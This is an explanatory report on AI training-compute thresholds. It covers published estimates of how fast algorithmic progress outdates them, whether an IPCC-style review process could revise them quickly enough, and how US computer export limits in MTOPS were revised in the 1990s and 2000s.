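# IPCC report timelines and the pace at which AI compute thresholds need revising

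## AI compute thresholds and IPCC reports

A compute threshold is an amount of computing used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a rule, duty or ban applies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. Compute thresholds go out of date, and somebody then has to weigh the evidence for changing them. If many governments share a threshold, they will all want to take part in that review. The IPCC has run reviews of this kind for more than three decades, which makes it a possible model, though a slow one.

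### Training compute and thresholds

Training a model means passing data through a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting them repeatedly until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

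FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips a year, though real training runs do not reach full rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, based on a newer chip's rental price, which they call rather optimistic.

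Researchers disagree about which operations to count. Most of the arithmetic has traditionally gone into pre-training, a long first stage, after which developers refine the model in shorter stages (fine-tuning). Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it many times. A year later, Heim co-wrote a broader proposal for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In that study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, with a few defined exceptions. They add that they would probably have recommended something else a year earlier. A body that reviewed thresholds would therefore have to update the definition of what is counted as well as the number.

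The consequences of crossing a threshold vary. A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a much stricter international agreement, under which states prohibit any training run above the threshold and check that other states do the same. Heim and Koessler favour a modest use, with the threshold as a first filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look. The precautions a developer takes should then depend on the results of that closer look. They compare this with the EU's rule for very large online platforms, which must assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. Nothing special happens at the 45 millionth user, but a regulator can check the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise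 concedes that thresholds in general impose a single cutoff on risks that mostly rise continuously.

Thresholds are based on training compute rather than capability mostly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Before training begins, a developer can estimate the compute from the planned design and the amount of data, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. Training compute also roughly correlates with capability. Researchers have found that more training compute brings lower error on the training task, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it.

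That is a chain of three imperfect correlations, and Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a very crude stand-in for risk. Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, questions whether it is usable at all. Erben and colleagues still rate it the best measure available before a model's release, but they report that its link to capability has weakened. This is partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning for longer when people use them, which a count of pre-training operations doesn't include.

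Researchers also keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with less training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Because the legal threshold stays fixed, developers will eventually be able to train the models regulators meant to cover with less compute than the threshold.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs, and the halving time is the number of months it takes for that amount to halve. Drift is the factor by which a threshold exceeds the compute now needed for the capability it was meant to cover. For example, if the halving time is twelve months, a threshold left unchanged for two years has a drift of four.

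Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. Models just above the threshold may turn out to be harmless. And as chips get cheaper, small companies start to cross a threshold that regulators set with large ones in mind, which makes the duties more burdensome and the oversight more expensive. Regulators therefore need to judge the evidence at each revision rather than simply lower the threshold on a fixed schedule.

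Several proposals call for that judgement to be made quickly. *The California Report* recommends thresholds that officials can readily update, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of thresholds, proposes giving regulators the power to revise them fast. For an international threshold, governments that do not trust one another would also have to accept the evidence behind the new number.

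### How the IPCC is organised

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, whose representatives form the Panel and meet in plenary session at least once a year. According to the IPCC's description of its structure, the Panel decides the budget, the scope and outline of each report, and whether to approve the finished report. It works by consensus, so disagreement can leave a question open for a long time. Governments have still not settled the timetable for the current reports, and they deferred the decision again in December 2026 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

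The Panel elects a Bureau, currently 34 people, to provide scientific leadership for one assessment cycle. During a cycle, the IPCC produces three working group reports and a synthesis report that draws them together. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting it. Each group's co-chairs and vice-chairs sit on the Bureau and also form the group's own smaller Bureau, which makes many of the practical choices described below.

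The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors judge how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. They are volunteers, and the IPCC doesn't pay its Bureau members either. The Working Group I report of the sixth cycle involved 234 authors, 14,000 publications and 1,891 individual expert reviewers, according to an IPCC infographic. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, advises would-be authors to expect about three years of work, with four week-long meetings and periods of full-time work when the drafts are put together. Most authors have other jobs, which limits how quickly they can finish a report, whatever the rules allow.

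### The steps of a report

A special report, which deals with one issue, goes through the same steps as a working group's volume of a full assessment. (It is also the closer match for a review of a compute threshold.) The written procedures of the IPCC (2013) and a shorter public account, the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, set out this order:

1. Scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts, and those whom the relevant Bureau selects draft an outline.
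2. Agreement on the outline. The Panel decides whether to have a report at all, and if so agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
3. Nomination and selection of authors. Governments and observer organisations put names forward, and the working group's Bureau chooses among them with an eye to expertise, range of views, region, gender and previous IPCC experience.
4. First draft. The authors write it from the published literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work.
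5. Expert review. Anyone with relevant expertise can register and send comments.
6. Second draft. The authors revise the chapters and write a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short front section that most readers in government will use.
7. Government and expert review. Both groups comment on the chapters and the summary at the same time.
8. Final draft. The authors revise everything again.
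9. Government comments on the summary. Governments send these in writing before they meet.
10. Approval session. Governments go through the summary sentence by sentence with authors in the room, and then endorse the report as a whole.

The endorsement in the last step comes in three strengths, and the IPCC uses an ordinary-sounding word for each. Approval means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line, and it applies to the summary for policymakers. Adoption means that they have agreed it section by section, roughly a page at a time; the longer part of a synthesis report gets this treatment. Acceptance is the lightest. Governments do not debate the wording of the chapters, but they recognise them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the subject. The cover of an accepted working group report even has to state that it is "not approved in detail", and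 responsibility for the chapters stays with their authors. (A technical paper, a shorter product based only on existing IPCC reports, needs none of the three.)

Governments approve the IPCC's scientific summaries line by line. An IPCC factsheet (2024) defends this practice because the discussion makes the statements clearer and the authors' presence keeps any change consistent with the chapters. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, stresses a political effect: approval makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its contents. Such approval could also help a shared compute threshold, because a government that has agreed to a sentence about how much training compute a dangerous capability now requires will find it awkward to dismiss that sentence a month later.

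Approving a summary would still not change any threshold. IPCC summaries have to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, so an AI body modeled on the IPCC would report the evidence and leave the new number to regulators or the parties to a treaty, who would need more time to decide.

### The minimum time for review

The IPCC procedures set lengths for the reviews in steps 5, 7 and 9. Unless the Panel decides otherwise, expert review should normally last eight weeks and never less than six, and each review that involves governments should last at least eight. Under these rules, the three reviews take at least 22 weeks (6 + 8 + 8), or about five months, and at least 24 if the expert review is of normal length. *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), from the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, gives the dates for review of the first draft of the current special report on cities as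 17 October to 12 December 2025, which is eight weeks.

Some governments want more time. In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) secretariat collected proposals from 19 delegations for changes to the rules, and India asked for at least 12 weeks between review periods. If that applied to all three reviews of a report, the 22 weeks would become 46 from the opening of the first review to the close of the last. The Panel left the subject to future sessions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations.

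These 22 weeks include no writing and are only about a seventh of the three years that authors spend on a report. Much of the rest goes to drafting and responding to reviews. The reports of the sixth cycle received 206,478 comments, according to an IPCC factsheet on review (2024). Authors must respond in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts. For Working Group I, that meant 74,849 comments, or about 320 for each of the 234 authors.

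The delay in a threshold review runs from the last evidence considered to the day the revised threshold takes effect, so the age of the evidence matters as much as the length of the work. In the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, authors could use only papers that journals had accepted by a cutoff one to three months before the final draft was complete. Governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on the summary. Even the newest paper in a report is therefore about three to five months past acceptance when the approval session opens, and regulators have not yet begun their work. It is unclear whether such a process can serve a threshold that may need changing within months.

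## How fast algorithmic progress outdates a compute threshold

How soon a compute threshold needs changing depends on the halving time, which published estimates put at anywhere from about two months to almost a year and a half. Some of that spread is noise, and the rest arises because researchers have measured several different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

A regulator needs only one of these quantities, the rate at which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. The compute needed is the smallest amount with which anyone can produce the capability, whether the saving comes from a better design, cleaner data, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Many of the researchers below were studying something else, such as how much algorithmic improvements have contributed to the best models, so their figures need some adjustment.

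Most estimates of algorithmic progress give a yearly factor r, meaning the compute needed falls r-fold in a year. The halving time in months is 12 / log2(r). A threefold fall each year gives a halving time of 7.6 months, and a tenfold fall gives 3.6 months.

### The eight-month figure

The best-known estimate covers the years before most thresholds existed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation recorded how well a model predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in an older standard collection, the Penn Treebank. The researchers had the details they needed for 231 models, and to these they fitted a formula in which prediction error depends on the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

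error = A / N^α + B / D^β

In the formula, more parameters or more training text reduce the error. The researchers also assumed that each parameter and each unit of text counts for more in a 2020 model than in a 2015 model, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, so the two rates of improvement add up to a single rate for compute. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well these predicted the error of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. People usually quote this as 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a fall in required compute of 2 to 6 times a year, which is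 about the same interval in other units.

Anson Ho, the first author, has since reviewed the whole literature and strongly criticized his own paper in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The paper's formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that true progress might be as much as nine times slower for this reason, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating. Updated data have also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, or a halving time of 2 to 20 months. The study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length.

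### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They removed improvements one at a time from a small language model of modern design and measured how much more compute it then needed for the same result. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten, whereas the eight-month trend implies about a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

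Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Around 2017, developers began replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which today's language models still use. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs, the advantage is 352-fold. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and amount of text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the 2022 correction, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

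That is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and an earlier version of the paper gave 6,930 instead of the current 3,360. But the dependence on scale matters for thresholds even if the exact numbers are wrong. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a critique of the whole literature, shows why with a thought experiment in which developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then make no further improvements, but keep training larger models. Since the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale, a method like Ho's would still record algorithmic progress every year. Yet a threshold set in 2018 would not become outdated, because nobody could reach the old capability with less compute than before.

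Byrnes concludes that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of the method. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of baseline. The same series of growing Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Regulators wrote today's thresholds with Transformers in mind, after the large one-time gain from dropping the LSTM had already occurred. Unless somebody finds another change of that size, the historical rate will overstate how quickly new designs outdate the thresholds.

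Byrnes also warns against treating similar estimates as confirmation of one another. Ho and colleagues' 8 months looks close to the fourfold yearly gain that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 (6 months), and to the threefold gain that other researchers inferred from prices (about 7½ months), but Byrnes thinks the three figures measure different things. Amodei's figure may include better use of the chips, which lowers the cost without reducing the number of operations, and the figure from prices concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

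Byrnes, who wrote his critique quickly and says he is no expert, checks the argument against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests splitting this 600-fold saving over seven years into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP count. Together they reduce it 40-fold, which means the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every 16 months. Even on this sceptic's estimate, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, though more slowly.

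Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds a similar rate using a different method. Since 2024, hobbyists and researchers have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, publishing details of every record. Gundlach compares these records with the 2019 starting point and gets a gain of 1.6 times a year, or a halving time of 17 months. Because the contest rules fix the training data, he then adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, which raises the rate to 2.2 times a year.

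Better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 onwards with public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that most of the improvement came from the datasets. They call it naive to conclude that the work on model design was therefore much less important. Holding data fixed makes sense for a researcher who wants to isolate algorithms, but it is a mistake for a regulator, since a developer can get under the threshold just as easily with a better dataset as with a better algorithm. The contest figure of 1.6 is therefore best read as a low estimate of how fast a threshold becomes outdated.

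### Estimates from recent models

The threefold figure from prices comes from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), who collected data on the cost of running models on benchmarks, or standard tests, between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Rates varied widely around the average. Before these adjustments, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on one science benchmark and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

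Falling prices for running AI models are weak evidence about how fast compute thresholds become outdated, partly because the thresholds apply to training. Developers can also use extra compute to train a small model so that it is cheap to run afterwards. Prices then fall while the training compute for that capability rises.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went back to training compute but replaced text prediction with a broader measure of capability. Good models outgrow most benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2021 with one from 2025. The researchers used the overlaps between tests, 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place all the models on one scale. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

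capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size gives the slope k. With b rising by 0.297 a year and k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate of k is the least certain part, because the researchers had only three usable families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The three families give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

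*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest estimate and the one closest to a regulator's question. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, and is the source for the top of the range of 3 to 60 that he cites. The paper tracks how the least training compute used to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks falls as new models come out. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year by the median across scores and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. One pair of Alibaba models makes a rapid fall plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

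When the estimate appeared, a critic objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove it. Their developers had apparently made up for inefficient training with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough by comparison. When MIRI's author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that claim. A broader objection remains, that results for single scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a method with that much scatter can't be very reliable. The two sides still made fairly similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. The critic predicted a 13-fold fall and the author a 20-fold one, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

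The objection about wasteful models also matters less here than in a study of algorithms. A regulator often learns how much compute a capability needs from the first model that has it. If that model was wasteful, the threshold starts too high, and competitors will soon build efficient models that fall below it. Much of this drift is a one-time correction, so it should not be projected forward for years.

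After weighing most of this evidence, Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that all the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says he might give a different answer on another day. His estimate is higher than most published figures partly because they barely capture post-training, the stages after pre-training in which developers now teach models to reason. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models alone were equivalent to about a tenfold reduction in compute. He also admits that his estimate looks suspicious over long periods. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3 would have to be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

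Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates and gets a more conservative 2.5 times a year, a doubling time of 9 months. He gives half the weight to the estimate based on prices because he is interested in the cost of running AI researchers. Two of the other three sources end in 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Halving time (months) |
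|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speed contest | Small model, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 17 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Origin* | Known inventions, relative to the LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price* | Cost of running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3× | 7.6 |
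| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50) | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, all training compute | 10× (2–50) | 3.6 (2–12) |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 |

The slower figures mostly come from small models, older models or fixed data. The faster ones come from recent models and benchmarks, which are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they rest on fewer data points. Eight months is a usable middle value for the halving time, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If it is wrong, the recent evidence suggests the true halving time is shorter.

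### The time budget

A halving time translates directly into a limit on how long a review and the threshold it produces can last. Write P for the revision interval, L for the delay and h for the halving time, all in months. On the day the reviewers stop taking evidence, the capability in question needs C FLOP, and they recommend C as the threshold. After t months the capability needs only C × 2^(−t/h), so the drift is 2^(t/h). The threshold takes effect at t = L and stays in force until its successor replaces it at t = L + P. Drift is therefore already 2^(L/h) on the first day, and its largest value is

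2^((P + L)/h)

A regulator who will tolerate a drift of at most k needs

P + L ≤ h × log2(k)

With a halving time of 8 months, a tolerated drift of 2 allows 8 months between the evidence and the threshold's replacement, and a drift of 4 allows 16. That time includes both the delay before the threshold takes effect and its time in force, so each month of delay shortens its useful life by a month. If the delay alone uses up the allowed time, revising more often does not help. For example, if the evidence is already 16 months old on a threshold's first day, drift never falls below 4, even if a new threshold arrives every week.

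Three to five months of such a time budget have passed when an IPCC report's approval session opens. With a tolerated drift of 2, governments then have three to five months left to choose a threshold, bring it into force and keep it in force.

How much drift to tolerate is a policy choice that the formula doesn't determine. A drift of 4 on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP means that a developer can reach the capability with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and not be covered by the threshold. A regulator can also delay revision by setting the threshold lower than the evidence requires. Starting at half of C adds one halving time before the threshold needs revising, but it also covers more models that lack the capability.

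The next table gives the drift for three halving times over reviews of different lengths. A six-month review would be very fast. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took 24 or 34 months, depending on the start date used, and a full assessment cycle takes 89 months.

| Months since the last evidence | h = 5 | h = 8 | h = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 28 | 8 | 3.3 |
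| 34 | 111 | 19 | 5.4 |
| 89 | 228,000 | 2,200 | 82 |

The bottom row is not credible as a forecast, because it assumes that a rate measured over a few years, with wide error bars, will hold for more than seven. With h = 5, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 4.4 × 10^19 after 89 months, which a single A100 chip at its full rated speed could perform in under two days. Barnett does think something like this will eventually end compute-based regulation, since there would be no large cluster left to monitor if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. From the bottom row, a regulator can safely conclude only that a threshold left unchanged for a whole assessment cycle will no longer have any known relation to the capability it was based on.

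### Why forecasting does not remove the cost of delay

If progress is steady, reviewers could allow for it in advance by estimating what the compute requirement will be when the threshold takes effect, or by writing a schedule of automatic reductions into the rule. Either approach would help a good deal, but how well it works depends on the estimate of h, and errors in h compound over time.

If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP at a report's evidence cutoff, six months later it will need 4.4 × 10^24 if the requirement halves every 5 months, or 7.4 × 10^24 if it halves every 14 months, a 1.7-fold difference. After 24 months, the two predictions are 3.6 × 10^23 and 3.0 × 10^24, an 8.5-fold difference. The ratio between them doubles about every eight months.

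If the reviewers assume a halving time of h = 8 months, they would set the threshold for conditions 24 months ahead at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true halving time is 5 months, developers could by then reach the capability with 3.5 times less compute than the threshold, compared with 28 times less if the reviewers had made no forecast. If the true halving time is 14 months, the threshold would be 2.4 times too low and would cover models that lack the capability. Over six months, the same two errors shrink to factors of 1.4 and 1.2, which few regulators would worry about.

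That calculation uses the original interval of 5 to 14 months, which is probably too narrow. With Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold progress a year, from the Epoch AI newsletter, the highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of 5 after six months and 625 after 24 months. A forecast can centre the threshold on the best guess, but reducing the error around that guess requires newer evidence.

### Whether revision has to come within months

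If a drift of up to a factor of 4 is tolerable, a threshold becomes outdated in about seven months at Ho's central guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year. At the slow end of his range, twofold a year, it takes 24 months. The common claim that thresholds need revision within months therefore holds for the middle of the range but is too strong for the slow end. A two-year process could barely keep up with twofold progress, and only if the two years included the threshold's time in force.

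All of these budgets assume a steady rate, but progress may come in jumps. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, rare large changes separate long periods of small refinements. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. A sudden tenfold saving equals about 27 months of ordinary drift at h = 8, and it exceeds a tolerance of 4 on the day it spreads, even if the regulator revised the threshold the week before. Between such jumps, frequent revisions would change little. The regulator would then gain more from a short delay and the power to open a review as soon as a jump occurs than from a short revision interval.

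An acceleration in progress can be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth and tested how quickly their benchmark scale would pick it up. Detection took two to three months under realistic conditions, and a review of the threshold could begin only after that. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Applied to real data, the method places a break in April 2024, after which capability grew almost twice as fast. That growth reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so a review would still have to work out how much of it bears on the threshold.

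Pre-training figures also leave out two developments that can outdate a threshold. One is post-training, where single techniques have often matched a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, according to estimates collected by Ho. The other is longer reasoning when models are used. MIRI's estimate includes part of this effect as a saving in training, because it scores recent models at their highest reasoning setting. Lowering the threshold to account for longer reasoning would be clumsy, since it would cover many small models that nobody intends to run for that long. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of reasoning may also need a large cluster, and inspectors would already be monitoring such clusters under the agreement he considers.

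However, developers train with benchmarks in mind, so scores can improve faster than the abilities that regulators worry about. Ho thinks this is a reason to be slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, though he can't say how much.

How quickly a threshold becomes outdated also depends on the kind of rule. Small models make some of their fastest gains on larger ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The EU's threshold attaches duties to large models without banning them, so developers will keep producing stronger models to distill. A ban on training above the threshold would stop them from doing so. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only in large training runs, a ban would also slow the discovery of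 better algorithms. The agreement that Barnett considers would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. He expects governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI development for more than a few months.

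## How compute thresholds have been revised in law

Legal limits on computing power are older than AI regulation. From the early 1990s, the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries it distrusted, and it had to raise the limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. EU governments and outside experts have asked the European Commission to change the EU's much newer threshold for AI models, with little visible result.

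### The US limit on computer exports

The export rules covered machines that could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons, break codes or manage a battlefield. They set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, while training compute is a total, but both are checkable and rather crude stand-ins for danger. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher MTOPS figure means more raw performance in principle but does not give a machine's actual performance on a given task.

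McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that the Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and that it rose to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) made a larger change, sorting countries into four tiers. Tier 1 held close allies, and tier 4 held countries such as Iran and North Korea, to which exports were essentially prohibited. Most disputes were about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. At first, civilian buyers in tier 3 had a higher limit than military ones.

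The table shows the limit that applied to China and Russia, with each change dated by when the President or the Commerce Department announced it.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 195 → 1,500 | 195 → 1,500 | about 24 |
| October 1995 | 1,500 → 7,000 | 1,500 → 2,000 | about 15 |
| July 1999 | 7,000 → 12,300 | 2,000 → 6,500 | 45 |
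| February 2000 | 12,300 → 20,000 | 6,500 → 12,500 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 → 28,000 | 12,500 → 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 28,000 → 85,000 | 28,000 → 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 85,000 → 190,000 | 85,000 → 190,000 | 12 |
| February 2006 | 190,000 → new unit | 190,000 → new unit | 49 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about a decade, roughly doubling each year on average, but the pace was very uneven. It did not change for almost four years, rose 27-fold for civilian buyers over the next 30 months, and then did not change for another four years. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so had the civilian limit stayed at its 1995 level, it would by then have covered many ordinary office machines.

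The burst of changes began on 1 July 1999, when the Clinton administration committed to reviewing the limits every six months, a schedule it roughly kept for a year and a half. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limit for tier 2, a group of lower-risk countries, to 20,000 MTOPS and added that the next review would probably raise it again, to between 32,000 and 36,000. Six months later the new limit was 33,000. Forecasting six months ahead seems to have worked well enough here, though the administration that made the forecast also set the limit.

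The schedule ended with the administration that announced it. President George W. Bush's administration raised the threshold once more, after twelve months, and then did not change it until 2006.

### The waiting period

Congress limited the President's control over the pace of revision in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act added a second, lower limit that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report that justified the change and then waiting 180 days.

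In August 1999, the civilian licence limit rose immediately from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000. The administration tied the military limit to the notification level, so the military limit did not change until then either.

Notification levels were reviewed every six months, but a new level took six months to come into force, so the President could announce a replacement before it applied. The level of 12,500 MTOPS, announced in February 2000, took effect on 14 August, eleven days after the President announced its replacement, 28,000 MTOPS. The new level could not take effect until 26 February 2001, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set out. By then the President had announced a level of 85,000 MTOPS, and the 28,000 level was in force for 22 days.

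Computer companies complained that a six-month wait made no sense for products that improved every three months. In May 2000, the House of Representatives took up an amendment whose main change was to cut the wait from 180 days to 60, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate voted 86 to 11 for the same cut in July, although the administration had asked for a wait of only 30 days, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (2000). The 60-day wait became law that October.

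After that, a change could take effect quickly. President Clinton announced the limit of 85,000 MTOPS on 10 January 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put it into force for licences nine days later, the day before he left office, and for notifications on 20 March. President Bush announced the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, and reported it to Congress on 2 January 2002, and it applied to both licences and notifications from 3 March (Federal Register, 2002). Congress kept a longer wait of 120 days for moving a country to a safer tier, a decision that did not depend on the speed of technology.

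Cutting the waiting period from 180 days to 60 shortened the delay in each revision by about four months. No plausible change to the review schedule could have saved as much time, because the administration was already making revisions every five to seven months.

### GAO's criticism of the evidence

The law also required the President's report to cover how widely other countries already sold computers between the old limit and the new one, every possible military use of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO had to review each report, and it found fault every time.

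GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the justifications for both of that year's threshold increases inadequate. The reports to Congress discussed single machines, although buyers could link many small uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted by GAO, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

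The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was less well supported. Its justification relied on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would sell them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server as of May 2002, and that some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had also written the letter that started the review. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not run a formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources for one.

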